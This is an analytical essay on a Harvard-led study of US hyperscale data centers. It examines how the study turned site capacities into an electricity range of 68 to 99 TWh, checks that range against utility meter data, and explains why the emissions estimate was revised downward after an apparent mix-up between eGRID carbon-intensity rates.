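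Guidi and colleagues also compared power density across climates, to see whether cooling needs were producing implausible differences. The medians were similar, at 1,550 watts per square meter in places that are hot all year, 1,600 in places with hot summers and 1,540 in cold ones. They take this as reassuring, and it does suggest that climate isn't distorting the model's estimates. But if the figures include cooling equipment, one might expect somewhat higher values in hot places, where sites need more of it. The similar medians therefore weakly suggest that some of the figures are for IT equipment alone, though only 13 sites are in the hottest group and power density varies far more within groups than between them.

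The team describes power density as a plausibility check, which is about all it can be, and doesn't claim that it validates the final estimates.

These errors matter more if they are mostly in the same direction. If each of the 397 capacities were wrong by about 25%, some too high and others too low, most of the errors would cancel and the total would typically be off by less than 2%. But if all the listed capacities were 10% too high, correcting them would lower the central estimate by about 7 TWh, to around 74 TWh. The study's range of 68 to 99 TWh doesn't account for such a bias, because all four scenarios use the same capacities.

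## How capacity was first turned into a single consumption figure

By early 2026 Guidi and colleagues had a capacity for each of the 403 sites but no record of how much electricity any of them had used. In the draft that has been on a Harvard website since February, they estimated consumption by multiplying capacity by 8,760 hours and by a single facility-load coefficient, *u*, of 0.663. This gave a single total of 93.66 TWh. The same formula later produced the published range. Baxtel supplied nearly all the capacities, but no one supplied a value for *u*.

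In its 2024 preprint, the team confusingly called this coefficient "uptime," which normally means the share of time that a system is running at all. For a large data center, that is close to 100%. In the 2024 supplement, Guidi and colleagues describe 75% uptime as running at full capacity for 75% of the year, and also write that the sites run all year without downtime. Both can't be literally true, but the energy use is the same either way. A 40 MW site that ran at full capacity for three quarters of the year and drew nothing for the rest would use as much electricity as one that drew a steady 30 MW all year. The team kept the word in the February draft, so a reader could easily conclude that the sites were switched off for a third of the year.

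### Adding up the sites

Every site gets the same *u*, so the only choice is what fraction to take of the 141 TWh that the 403 sites would use at full load.

The table shows the team's successive coefficients applied to a site with the median capacity and to the whole sample. The first row is hypothetical because the team never applied 0.75 to these 403 sites.

| Coefficient | Where the team used it | 36 MW site (GWh a year) | All 403 sites (TWh a year) |
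|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2024 preprint | 237 | 106 |
| 0.663 | February 2026 draft | 209 | 93 |
| 0.58 | Central scenario, June 2026 | 183 | 82 |

The right coefficient for a national total is the average load weighted by capacity, which may differ from the load of a typical site. Suppose a 20 MW site runs at 50% and a 100 MW site runs at 70%. The plain average of their loads is 60%, but together they draw 80 MW out of 120, or 67%. If large new campuses run at higher loads than small older buildings, a coefficient based on the typical building will make the total too low. The team couldn't check this because it had no load data for individual sites.

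### Why PUE doesn't appear

Multiplying by PUE would count cooling and electrical losses twice, since the capacity figure already includes them. At Berkeley Lab's national average PUE of 1.4, that mistake would raise the central estimate from 82 TWh to 115 TWh, an error larger than the gap between the study's lowest and highest scenarios.

The mistake is easy to make because data providers measure capacity differently. The telecommunications research firm TeleGeography tracks the total utility power allocated to a data center, which can go straight into the formula. Epoch AI (2026) ranks sites by the power available to their computing hardware, which must first be multiplied by the site's PUE. It lists about 2,263 MW for the completed version of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so a PUE of 1.2 would give a facility capacity of about 2,700 MW. Baxtel's sales page doesn't specify whether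 its figures are for the whole facility or only the computing hardware.

PUE also matters to the next step, in which the team applied a coefficient worked out for servers to entire buildings. Suppose a site's computers can draw 30 MW and average 20 MW, and its PUE is a constant 1.2. The whole site can then draw 36 MW and averages 24 MW. The average is two thirds of the maximum in both cases, because the overhead multiplies both figures equally. A server coefficient therefore works for a building only if cooling and losses rise and fall in proportion to the computing, and the building's capacity is exactly what its installed computers need at their busiest.

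### Where 0.663 came from

The number comes from Berkeley Lab's assumptions about ordinary servers in hyperscale data centers, in the lab's 2024 report. Guidi and colleagues combined two of them:

0.488 × 1.0 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663

The lab averages the power draw of a working server and an idle one, expressed as a share of maximum power. The server works at full power for 48.8% of the hours and idles at 34.2% of full power for the other 51.2%. Over the year, it draws an average of 66.3% of its maximum power while doing 48.8% of the work it could do, and the difference is entirely the power it draws while idle.

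The inputs for utilization and idle power appear to be 2024 values linearly interpolated between estimates for other years. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that hyperscale servers averaged 45% utilization in 2014 and would reach 50% in 2027, which gives 48.8% for 2024. They put idle power at 36% of the maximum in 2023 and 27% in 2028, which gives 34.2% for 2024. Both inputs therefore depend partly on where the lab expected the industry to be a few years later, and neither is a measurement of servers in 2024.

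In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues describe these servers as running "at full utilization" for 48.8% of hours. Berkeley Lab didn't mean that literally. Shehabi and colleagues explain that ordinary servers handle a continuously varying workload, and that the two states are a convenient way of writing an interpolation. A server with an average workload of 48.8% is assumed to draw power 48.8% of the way from idle to maximum:

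0.342 + 0.488 × (1 − 0.342) = 0.663

The answer is the same if power rises in a straight line with workload. The two-state assumption is more realistic for servers that train AI models, which are either in a training run or waiting for one.

Small changes in average workload or idle power would have changed the national total by several terawatt-hours. Raising the average workload by five percentage points adds 0.033 to the coefficient, or about 4.6 TWh. Idle power is also uncertain. Shehabi and colleagues note that recent servers in the SPEC benchmarking database idle at 20–25% of their maximum power, although servers in that database tend to be more efficient than the ones most operators buy. With idle power at 25%, the coefficient would be 0.616 and the total about 87 TWh.

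The 0.663 coefficient describes servers without AI chips, which is a more awkward problem for a study prompted by the AI boom. The same Berkeley report separately assumes that AI servers draw 70% of their rated power, the figure on the specification sheet, when working and 20% when idle. It also assumes that training servers work 80% of the time and inference servers, which answer users' requests, 40%. A training server therefore averages 60% of its rated power and an inference server 40%. Those percentages aren't directly comparable with 0.663, which is a share of the most power a server draws in practice, usually less than its rating. As shares of the power the AI servers draw while working, the averages are about 86% and 57%. Because 0.663 falls between them, including AI servers could have raised or lowered the coefficient, depending on the mix of training and inference, which operators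 don't publish.

Still, 0.663 was an improvement on 0.75, because readers can trace it to a published source and challenge its inputs. The 2024 preprint gave no derivation for 0.75. The main weakness of 0.663 is that it applies a figure for servers to whole buildings. Guidi and colleagues later acknowledged that it probably overstates the load, because companies build sites with more capacity than their servers normally need.

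The Berkeley report itself gives a lower figure for whole data centers, an "average capacity utilization rate" of 50%. Shehabi and colleagues used it to convert their 2028 forecast from energy to power, reversing the same formula to turn 325 to 580 TWh into 74,000 to 132,000 MW. They meant it as a round figure for data centers of every kind, so it isn't a direct estimate for hyperscale sites. Applied to the 403 sites, it would give about 70 TWh, near the bottom of the range the Harvard-led team eventually published.

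### The draft's result

In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues assumed 0.663 for the entire sample. This gave 93.66 TWh, or 2.10% of US electricity consumption in 2022. They associated the 93.66 TWh with more than 52 million tons of CO2.

The June preprint gives 93.5 TWh rather than 93.66 TWh for the same coefficient. The difference corresponds to roughly 30 MW of capacity across the whole sample, which is less than one average site. The team may have revised an entry or re-estimated some of the six missing capacities, but the sample was almost unchanged between the two versions. Nearly all of the drop from 93.66 TWh to the later central figure of 82 TWh comes from the change in the coefficient.

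Two decimal places were far too many for this estimate. A change of 0.01 TWh in the total corresponds to a change of about 0.00007 in *u*, and the team could not have known *u* to even two digits.

The percentage is also hard to compare with other estimates because the sources imply different totals for US consumption. If 93.66 TWh is 2.10% of the total, the country used about 4,460 TWh in 2022. But in their 2024 preprint, Guidi and colleagues equated 192.64 TWh with 4.59% of 2022 consumption, which implies only about 4,200 TWh. Berkeley Lab's figures imply about 4,000 TWh for 2023. These totals probably count different things, since national demand doesn't change that much in a year. With Berkeley Lab's total, the draft's estimate would be 2.3% of US electricity. The later figure of 1.8% seems to use a base similar to the draft's, and would be about 2.0% with Berkeley Lab's total. The larger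 base doesn't affect the terawatt-hours, but it slightly understates the study's percentages relative to Berkeley Lab's 4.4% for all data centers in 2023.

In the abstract, Guidi and colleagues wrote that hyperscale data centers accounted for "at least" 2.10% of US electricity. The draft's calculation couldn't establish that minimum. The team had left out 272 of the 675 listed sites, and including them could only raise the total, but the coefficient of 0.663 was an estimate that could be too high or too low. With a coefficient of 0.58, the same 403 sites come to 1.8%. The missing sites might make up the difference or more. In June, the team dropped the claim and wrote that its totals were not "a strict lower bound."

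### A leftover in the June preprint

One table in the June supplement still seems to use the old coefficient, because its figure for the median site, 209 GWh a year, fits 0.663 rather than 0.58. The median couldn't have shifted for another reason. Multiplying every site's capacity by the same coefficient keeps the sites in the same order, so the site with the median capacity also has the median electricity use.

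The table's other figures mostly support this reading. The middle half of the sites use between 128 and 290 GWh in the table, and the corresponding capacities on the February draft's map are 21 and 50 MW. At 0.663, a 50 MW site uses 290 GWh, which matches the table, while a 21 MW site uses 122 GWh, slightly less than the table gives. A lower quartile of 22 MW would fit, so the map and the table may differ in rounding or in the version of the data. At 0.58, the two capacities would give about 107 and 254 GWh, both well below the table's values.

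This is an inference from arithmetic, and Guidi and colleagues don't say which coefficient they used for the table. If it is right, the national totals are unaffected, but 209 GWh overstates the typical site's consumption in the central scenario by about 14%.

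## Why the 2026 revision gave a range of 68 to 99 TWh

In the June 2026 preprint, Guidi and colleagues replaced the coefficient of 0.663 with four values between 0.48 and 0.70, so the single total became a range. They had concluded that 0.663, a figure for servers, was probably too high for whole buildings.

The size of the correction comes from a power-flow model, which calculates the electricity lost between a site's main connection and its servers and cooling equipment. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues used the model in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* to compare ways of powering AI data centers, including solar panels with batteries and on-site gas turbines. According to Guidi and colleagues, the model shows that applying a server's coefficient to a whole building overstates the load by about 9 to 18 percentage points. For the 403 sites, that is 13 to 25 TWh a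 year.

### From a server's maximum to a building's

Anyone designing a private power supply needs to know the largest load it might have to meet. Newkirk and colleagues calculate it like this:

design load = number of servers × maximum power per server × PUE in the hottest hours × 1.05

The PUE here is the 99th percentile, so the actual PUE is higher for only about 88 hours a year. The 1.05 is a margin for equipment failures. The servers each hold eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and draw 7.3 kW on average while training AI models, with a maximum of 8.5 kW.

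A site with 1,000 of these servers might have a PUE that averages 1.2 but reaches 1.3 in the hottest hours. Its design load would be 8.5 MW × 1.3 × 1.05, or 11.6 MW, and its average load would be 7.3 MW × 1.2, or 8.8 MW. The building would therefore run at 75% of its capacity on average, even though its servers run at 86% of their maximum.

The gap widens if the designer uses the 10.2 kW rating on the server's specification sheet. The design load rises to 13.9 MW, and the building's average load drops to 63% of capacity, even though the servers are doing the same work. These results are close to the 75.1% and 62.1% that Guidi and colleagues quote from the model for AI training sites.

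The same allowances also closely reproduce the team's figures for ordinary servers. Starting from 0.663 and allowing for the hottest hours and the 5% margin gives 0.58. Sizing the building by the servers' ratings as well, with the same ratio of 8.5 to 10.2, gives 0.49. The team's two lower scenarios are 0.58 and 0.48. The PUE values in this example are assumptions, so the match doesn't prove that the model works this way for ordinary servers. But it does suggest that the two scenarios describe the same servers doing the same work in buildings whose designers used different figures for maximum power.

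The formula does not account for space left empty for future growth. It uses the number of servers in the building and assumes that they are all running. If a third of a building's racks are empty, its actual coefficient will be well below any value the formula produces.

### The four scenarios

| Coefficient | Electricity (TWh a year) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 67.7 | Ordinary servers, in buildings sized for the servers' rated power |
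| 0.58 (central) | 81.8 | Ordinary servers, in buildings sized for the highest power measured in use |
| 0.663 | 93.5 | The server coefficient applied directly to buildings, as in the February draft |
| 0.70 | 98.6 | Sites that mostly train AI models |

Guidi and colleagues kept 0.663 as a scenario for continuity with earlier work. This is an odd choice, since 0.663 represents the method they had just corrected, but dropping it wouldn't change the range because 0.70 sets the upper end.

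The scenario's value of 0.70 is a judgment and lies between the model's two results for AI training. The higher result, 0.751, would give a total of 106 TWh, above the published range. However, the scenario applies 0.70 to all 403 sites, and the team says relatively few were specialized for AI. If a fifth of the capacity ran at 0.751 and the rest at 0.58, the average would be 0.61 and the total about 87 TWh.

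The model's figures for AI training are also on the high side, because Newkirk and colleagues assume, in what they call an idealization, that training runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. This suits their purpose, since a private power system that can supply a constant load should cope with an easier one, but it isn't a good way to estimate average use. If the servers sat idle a fifth of the time, as Berkeley Lab assumes, the 1,000-server site would average about 65% of its capacity if its designers sized it by measured power and 54% if they sized it by ratings, both below 70%.

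*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) also suggests that 0.70 is a high average. It used measured AI workloads to simulate a site with 10 MW of computing equipment running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs. When every server was in use at once, the equipment drew at most about 7.3 MW, or 73% of its rating. The average over a year must be lower unless the site is always full. A fleet could average 0.70 if its designers had sized the buildings tightly and its operators kept them very busy, but that seems unlikely for 403 sites that also host ordinary cloud computing.

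### Checking the central value

Guidi and colleagues give two reasons for choosing 0.58 as the central value. It agrees with the power-flow model, and it agrees with a calculation of their own that they describe as independent. The calculation starts with a new figure for the servers:

0.488 × 0.85 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.59

This is the sum that gave 0.663, except that a working server now draws 85% of its rated power instead of 100%. The team then adds cooling and divides by a margin for the building's extra capacity:

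*u* = 0.59 × PUE ÷ 1.30

Lei and Masanet's modeling gives an average PUE of 1.32 for PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia and Ohio. A site there with 100 MW of servers would use an average of 59 MW for computing and 78 MW in total. Its capacity would be 130 MW, so *u* is 78/130, or 0.60. The team repeated this calculation for the eight balancing authorities with the most hyperscale load. The results range from 0.54 on the mild Pacific coast to 0.64 in Texas, with an average of 0.59 when weighted by electricity use.

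That is very close to 0.58, but the result depends on the figure of 1.30, which the team calls illustrative. In PJM, 100 MW of servers running at full power would need 132 MW in average weather, slightly more than the 130 MW available. The calculation works only if the servers peak at 85 MW, as assumed, which reduces the site's need to 112 MW and leaves a 16% margin for hot days, breakdowns and growth. In Texas, where the PUE is 1.42, the margin is only 8%.

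Using 1.30 everywhere also explains why the hottest region has the highest coefficient. A higher PUE raises the average load in the formula but not the capacity. Designers would install more equipment in a hot climate, which Newkirk and colleagues account for by including PUE in the design load. Doing so would cancel most of the difference. The spread from 0.54 to 0.64 therefore comes mostly from the formula and is weak evidence that Texas sites run closer to their limits.

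The team tested how much the average changes with other inputs. The totals in brackets are the estimated electricity use of the 403 sites under each coefficient.

| Server figure | Margin of 1.20 | Margin of 1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.663 | 0.71 (100 TWh) | 0.66 (93 TWh) |
| 0.59 | 0.64 (90 TWh) | 0.59 (83 TWh) |

The value that matches the central scenario is the lowest of the four. The team tried a smaller margin but not a larger one, so the test could only raise the coefficient. A margin of 1.50, which doesn't seem excessive for a site that expects to add servers, would give 0.51 and about 72 TWh. Depending on which plausible margin is used, the check could support almost any value in the published range.

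The 0.59 also has a smaller problem. Berkeley Lab's idle power of 34.2% is a share of the most a server draws in practice, not of its rating. If the working power needs the 15% reduction, so does the idle power, and the server figure becomes 0.56. The average coefficient then also falls to 0.56, which gives a total of about 79 TWh. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the margin.

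The check is also less independent than the team's description suggests. Its figures for server workload and idle power come from Berkeley Lab, as do the server parameters in the power-flow calibration that the check is meant to confirm. Both methods use Lei and Masanet's work on cooling, and Newkirk, Lei and Masanet all co-authored Berkeley Lab's 2024 report. This overlap doesn't make the inputs wrong, but if Berkeley Lab's workload figure is too high, both methods will give results that are too high. The main new input in the check is the margin, and the team has no data for it.

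In the supplement, Guidi and colleagues reasonably call the result "an order-of-magnitude calibration" of the range. The check shows that 0.58 isn't absurd, but it can't show that 0.58 is better than 0.50 or 0.65.

### What the range means

Guidi and colleagues chose four coefficients, multiplied the same total capacity by each, and reported the lowest and highest results, 68 and 99 TWh. This range is not a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a statistical procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. They had no sample of measured loads for such a procedure. They also assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios, so the true figure could be outside the range, and the method gives no reason to treat 82 TWh as the most likely value.

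Using one coefficient for every site ignores the differences between sites, but that alone would have little effect on the national total. If the coefficients of individual sites typically differed from the average by 0.15, in either direction and regardless of site size, most of the differences would cancel across 403 similar sites, leaving an error of around 1 TWh. The 31 TWh gap between the lowest and highest scenarios comes from uncertainty about the average, which adding more sites wouldn't reduce.

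The differences matter much more in places with few sites. The scenarios give a range of about 1.0 to 1.5 TWh for Wyoming, which has two sites in the sample. If one of them were half empty, or training a model around the clock, the state's true consumption could easily fall outside that range. The same goes for individual sites, which matters because the team's public dashboard gives figures down to the county level.

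The range also doesn't account for the missing sites or any errors in Baxtel's capacities. If the capacities could all be 10% too high or too low, with the coefficient still between 0.48 and 0.70, the range would widen to about 61 to 108 TWh.

Accounting for data centers that are still adding servers would lower the total. Filling a new site can take years, but the calculation gives it the same coefficient as an established one. If a fifth of the capacity belonged to sites running at half their eventual load, the central estimate would fall by a tenth, to about 74 TWh. The preprint doesn't estimate how much of the sample was new.

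Guidi and colleagues describe their results as "bounded scenario-based estimates." The bounds cover only uncertainty in the load coefficient, and they hold only if its true average is between 0.48 and 0.70.

### What meters show

No public source gives meter readings for the 403 sites. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centers only in March 2026. The surveys are voluntary, and the agency plans to ask each of 196 companies about at least one site (EIA, 2026). But utilities and grid operators already meter their customers, and some have published totals for groups of data centers.

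The figures closest to the team's central value come from Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, California, whose records cover more than 60 data centers. The California Energy Commission's *Data Center Forecast* (2025) used those records to estimate that a data center's peak load is about 67% of its capacity, and Cooper (2025), in *2025 IEPR*, kept the same figure for the state's next forecast. Peak load is higher than average load, so the 67% can't be compared directly with *u*. In another set of slides, the commission estimates that average load is 79% of peak load. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.53, which would mean about 75 TWh for the 403 sites.

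However, those slides are ambiguous about whether "capacity" means the capacity of the computers or of the whole site. Their example multiplies the load of the computers alone by a PUE of 1.2, which would make the average about 0.64 of computing capacity. If the 67% already refers to the whole site, as the simpler formula in the commission's forecast suggests, 0.53 is the right comparison.

The evidence from Virginia covers many more sites of the kind in the study. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, has collected detailed meter data from its data center customers since 2013. Blackwell (2025) reports in *Data Center Forecasting* that their billing demand, the peak on which the utility bases its charges, was 3,584 MW in 2024. That was 44% of the 8,115 MW contracted in their signed service agreements for that year. He puts the industry's load factor, its average load divided by its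 peak, at about 90%, so the average load was around 40% of contracted capacity, well below the team's lowest scenario.

The 90% load factor shows that data centers' demand is steady, with an average close to its peak. It doesn't support a high coefficient, because a site that draws a constant 40 MW from a 100 MW connection has a load factor of 100% but a coefficient of 0.40.

For 2025, Blackwell (2026) reports a peak of 4 GW, measured when demand on the wider system was highest, and 9.8 GW of service agreements. The peak is about 45% of the 8.9 GW of agreements listed for 2025. This is a slightly fairer comparison than the 41% obtained with 9.8 GW, because the chart in his earlier slides shows the agreements rising in steps and reaching 9.8 GW only in 2027.

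The pattern is similar in Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the grid. ERCOT's slides, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025), list a group of operating data centers approved to draw 2,805 MW. As of February 2025, the most they had drawn was 1,397 MW, about half the approved amount, and their average draw would be lower.

*Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, had the most detailed data, with meter readings from 54 Texas sites covering between one and almost six years. The sample included 34 hyperscale sites, seven colocation sites and 13 cryptocurrency mines. They found that a site's highest load typically leveled off after two years at 40% to 50% of its approved connection. The peak on an ordinary day was about 20% of the connection for the first 1,000 days of operation and rose gradually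 to 30% by the end of the 5.5 years observed. Average loads were lower than these daily peaks.

If those percentages applied to the Harvard-led team's sites, the 403 would use no more than about 42 TWh. They probably don't apply directly, because the published averages include the mines, which often shut down when electricity is expensive, and the averages for later years depend on the few sites that had been open that long. Still, three quarters of the sample were ordinary data centers, and it is hard to see how they could have averaged close to 58% of their connection capacity.

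The table shows these figures next to the team's range of 0.48 to 0.70. The average for Virginia and both figures for Silicon Valley Power's sites are calculated as if the utilities' rounded ratios were exact.

| Sites | Compared with | Peak load | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Power, 60+ sites | Stated capacity | 67% | About 53% |
| Dominion customers, 2024 | Service agreements | 44% | About 40% |
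| ERCOT data centers, February 2025 | Approved connection | About 50% | Not published |
| 54 Texas sites | Approved connection | 40–50% | Below 20–30% |

The relevance of Dominion's 40% depends on whether a service agreement or an approved connection measures the same thing as Baxtel's capacity figures. Newkirk and colleagues write that operators usually contract for the most their site could theoretically need. If so, the contracted capacity is close to the facility capacity in the Harvard formula, and Dominion's 40% would imply a national total of about 56 TWh.

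Blackwell gives good reasons to think that data center companies contract for more power than their installed equipment needs. They want the power connection before they have the load, and colocation firms compete for the same tenants, so several may reserve power for business that only one of them will win. Cloud companies take three to five years to grow into their capacity, and colocation firms take five to seven. A contract may therefore cover buildings that don't exist yet, which Baxtel would list as planned capacity and the team would leave out. Dominion's figures would be consistent with a coefficient of 0.58 if contracted power were about 1.45 times the capacity that Baxtel lists as operating. That ratio is quite possible in a market growing this quickly, but no one has published a comparison of the two.

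Rosenberg and colleagues come closest, because they also used Baxtel's database. Like the Harvard-led team, they define capacity to include cooling and power equipment. They report that individual sites seldom reach either their approved connection or "the capacity reported in the press and company websites," which are among Baxtel's sources. This suggests that contracts don't explain the whole gap. They forecast that the 10.2 GW of capacity installed in the ERCOT region in 2025, including mines, would use 25 TWh that year, or 28% of what it could use. But they calculated the energy from loads on summer afternoons, when miners tend to cut back to avoid high charges, so 28% is probably too low for the full year.

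Dominion's figures also allow a rough check on the electricity total that doesn't depend on the sites' capacities. A billing demand of 3,584 MW and a load factor of 90% imply that its data center customers used about 28 TWh in 2024. Allowing for growth, they would have used close to 30 TWh in the study's twelve months. Guidi and colleagues attribute 21 TWh to Virginia's 142 hyperscale sites in the central scenario, or about 70% of that. The highest scenario gives 25 TWh, or 85%, which leaves little for the other data centers Dominion serves. The lowest gives 17 TWh, a little under 60%. The comparison is inexact because electricity cooperatives supply some of Virginia's data centers and the true hyperscale share is unknown, but the central estimate seems possible and the highest seems unlikely.

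Overall, the metered evidence favors the lower half of the range, and the true average may well be below 0.48. None of these sources shows a group of data centers averaging 66% or 70% of its whole-site capacity over a year. The strongest argument for keeping 0.58 is that contracts and connections probably overstate what operators have built. Testing this would require meter readings and Baxtel capacities for the same buildings, and ERCOT's consultants have had both for at least part of Texas.

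## Why the emissions estimate fell between June and November 2026

The study's central emissions estimate fell by 42% in five months, while its electricity estimate stayed at 68 to 99 TWh. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues attributed 37 to 54 million metric tons of CO2 a year to the 403 sites, with a central estimate of 44.6 million. For the published paper, Dominici gives 21 to 31 million, with a central estimate of 25.7 million. The team calculates emissions after estimating electricity use, so neither this revision nor any objection to the emissions method changes the electricity estimate.

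The June figure was probably too high because the team divided each region's emissions by the output of its fuel-burning plants alone, leaving out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power. This is an inference from the numbers, since Dominici's post gives the new totals without mentioning the old ones.

### From a site to its power plants

Gorka, Rhodes and Roald (2024) point out in *ElectricityEmissions.jl* that in a grid with many plants and many users, physics provides no unambiguous way to trace electricity from a power plant to a particular building. Researchers therefore need a rule for dividing up the emissions. Guidi and colleagues split each site's demand among the plants in its balancing authority in proportion to each plant's annual generation, as they did in their 2024 preprint.

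The plant figures come from eGRID, the US Environmental Protection Agency's database of power plants' generation and emissions. The team used 4,819 plant records from eGRID2023, which covers the calendar year 2023. For each plant, the calculation is:

emissions = data centers' demand × plant's share of regional generation × plant's emissions per kWh

Suppose a region has a coal plant that generates 20 TWh a year at 1,000 grams of CO2 per kWh, a gas plant that generates 40 TWh at 410 grams, and a nuclear plant that generates 40 TWh and emits nothing. A group of data centers using 1 TWh gets 0.2 TWh from coal, 0.4 from gas and 0.4 from nuclear. This emits 200,000 tons of CO2 from coal and 164,000 from gas, an average of 364 grams per kWh.

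Dividing the region's total emissions by its total generation also gives 364 grams of CO2 per kWh. The plant-by-plant step therefore does not make the total more accurate, though it does show which fuels supply the sites. The result depends on each region's *carbon intensity*, the grams of CO2 emitted per kWh.

Across all 403 sites, this method assigns about 54% of the electricity to fossil fuels (38% gas, 15% coal and a little oil), 21% to nuclear and 25% to renewables.

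PJM has the most influence on the total. The June supplement lists 37.5 TWh of demand there, but that table seems to use the old coefficient of 0.663, because it lists 5.3 TWh for ERCOT, which lies entirely within Texas, while the central estimate for all of Texas is 4.6 TWh. With a coefficient of 0.58, PJM's demand would be about 33 TWh, or 40% of the total rather than nearly half.

### What changed

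| | June preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, central (TWh) | 82 | 82 |
| Share from fossil fuels | 54% | 54% |
| CO2, central (million tons) | 44.6 | 25.7 |
| CO2, range (million tons) | 37–54 | 21–31 |
| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 545 | about 314 |
| Demand on grids dirtier than the US average | about 90% | about a quarter |

The 314 comes from dividing the published emissions by the central electricity estimate. The two emissions ranges don't even overlap, because each covers only the uncertainty in how hard the sites were running. An error in carbon intensity shifts the whole range. (The climate journalist Emily Atkin gave the study's result as 31 million tons, which is the top of the published range and assumes the highest load.)

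The revision also reversed one of the study's main findings. In June, Guidi and colleagues reported that electricity for hyperscale sites was 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average of about 370 grams per kWh, and concluded that the sites were concentrated on dirtier grids. In the published figures, that electricity was about 15% less carbon-intensive than the average.

### Dividing by the wrong electricity

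The main clue is a label in the June preprint. Guidi and colleagues call PJM's rate a "combustion CI," short for carbon intensity, and give it as 536 grams per kWh. EPA's *Technical Guide for eGRID2023* (2025) defines two rates that are easy to confuse:

total output rate = emissions ÷ all electricity generated

combustion rate = emissions ÷ electricity generated by burning fuel

In the three-plant region, the total output rate is 364 grams. The combustion rate is 607 grams because its denominator excludes the nuclear plant's 40 TWh. Multiplying a data center's whole demand by 607 treats it as using no nuclear power. EPA recommends total output rates for estimating the emissions from electricity use.

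The preprint's figures for PJM allow a simple test. Coal supplied 13.8% of PJM's electricity and gas 45.5%. At typical emission rates of 1,000 grams per kWh for coal and 410 for gas, the average across all electricity is about 325 grams per kWh. Dividing that by the 60% share supplied by fossil fuels gives about 540, close to the team's 536.

The national figures support the same conclusion. Applying the same typical rates to a mix of 15.2% coal and 38.2% gas gives about 309 grams per kWh, close to the published 314. The June figure of 545 is inconsistent with the preprint's own fuel mix. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, so fossil-fuel plants would have had to emit about 1,010 grams per kWh to produce that average. That would be plausible if they all burned coal, but gas supplied about 70% of the fossil share.

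EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) gives total output rates for 2023, which allow a check of several regions without assumptions about coal and gas. EPA uses its own subregions, so the table shows the lowest and highest rates where a grid spans more than one. All figures are in grams of CO2 per kWh.

| Area | June preprint | EPA total output rate |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 536 | 268–413 |
| Texas | 535 | 335 |
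| Southwest Power Pool (Great Plains) | 738 | 391–417 |
| Oregon | 440 | 287 (wider Northwest) |

No mix of PJM's main subregions could average 536, since the dirtiest is at 413. Texas offers the clearest comparison because EPA's subregion there closely matches ERCOT's territory. The gap between 535 and 335 would arise if fuel-burning plants generated about 63% of the state's electricity, which is plausible.

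This also explains why the share of demand on dirtier-than-average grids fell from 90% to a quarter. A region that burns only gas has a combustion rate of about 410 grams, however many dams or reactors it also has. That is above the national average of 370, which counts all generation, so almost every region looked dirtier than average. With total output rates, PJM and Texas fall below the average, while the Southwest Power Pool and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, probably stay above it. Together those two have about 17% of the demand, and Wyoming and some smaller regions could make up the rest of the quarter.

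Oregon also seems to have fallen in the rankings. In June it had the second-highest emissions of any state, after Virginia, despite its hydropower. Focal News attributes about half the published total to Virginia, Iowa and Ohio. Leaving dams out of the calculation would inflate Oregon's emissions more than most states', so its apparent drop is another sign that the June estimate omitted them, though a local news summary is weak evidence.

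Newer power plant data can't explain a change this large. When Guidi and colleagues replaced the 2022 edition of eGRID with the 2023 edition, their central emissions estimate fell by only 3%, from 46.0 to 44.6 million tons. PJM also didn't briefly become a high-carbon grid. AEP Energy's *Bi-Annual Environmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) puts PJM's average emission rate for 2025 at 772.5 pounds per MWh, or about 350 grams per kWh.

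The formula in the June supplement is correct, since it divides by all generation, so the team probably used the wrong eGRID rates in its calculation. The published paper may simply apply the method already described in the preprint.

Earlier versions probably had the same problem. In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues put carbon intensity at 52% above a national average of 369 grams, or about 561 grams. That matches the June preprint's figure of 562 grams for the 2022 edition of eGRID. The team's 2024 preprint had a similar rate, 548 grams. If its emissions total fell by the same proportion as the hyperscale estimate, it would be about 61 million tons, the same as Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023. The two studies cover different sites and periods, so some of that agreement is luck, but the error could explain most of the gap between their original estimates, which had seemed to come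 from different methods.

The published figure of 25.7 million tons is the better one to use. It is about 2.4 times the 10.5 million tons that the team cites for hyperscale sites in 2018, a smaller rise than the 3.6-fold increase in electricity use. The smaller rise is consistent with US power companies replacing coal with gas and renewables over that period.

### Average and marginal emissions

Even with the right rates, the study doesn't estimate how much lower US emissions would be without these data centers. It uses average rates, which are a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity, as Resources' *Improving Public Data on the Carbon Intensity of the US Electric Grid* explains. The effect of extra demand depends on the *marginal* rate, which PJM's *Emissions* defines as the emissions caused by producing the last megawatt on the system.

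In the three-plant region, the nuclear plant is probably already running at full capacity. A new data center would make the gas or coal plant generate more electricity, so each extra kWh would add 410 grams of emissions if it came from gas or 1,000 grams if it came from coal, compared with the average of 364.

Fuel-burning plants usually respond to extra demand, so the June figure may have happened to be closer to a marginal estimate. But it was an average over all fuel-burning plants, including those that would have run anyway. eGRID has a separate "nonbaseload" rate intended to isolate the plants that respond. It includes all the output of plants running below 20% of their capacity, none from those above 80%, and a share in between that falls as a plant runs harder. EPA advises against using that rate for carbon footprints.

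Guidi and colleagues acknowledge the difference, writing that decisions about where or when to run a new data center need methods that model the resulting change in emissions. They leave that work to future research. This is a reasonable limit for an accounting study, but Dominici goes further in her post. She notes that each kWh used in Wyoming caused over twice the emissions of a kWh used in Oregon, and concludes that location affects a data center's climate impact almost as much as what the data center does.

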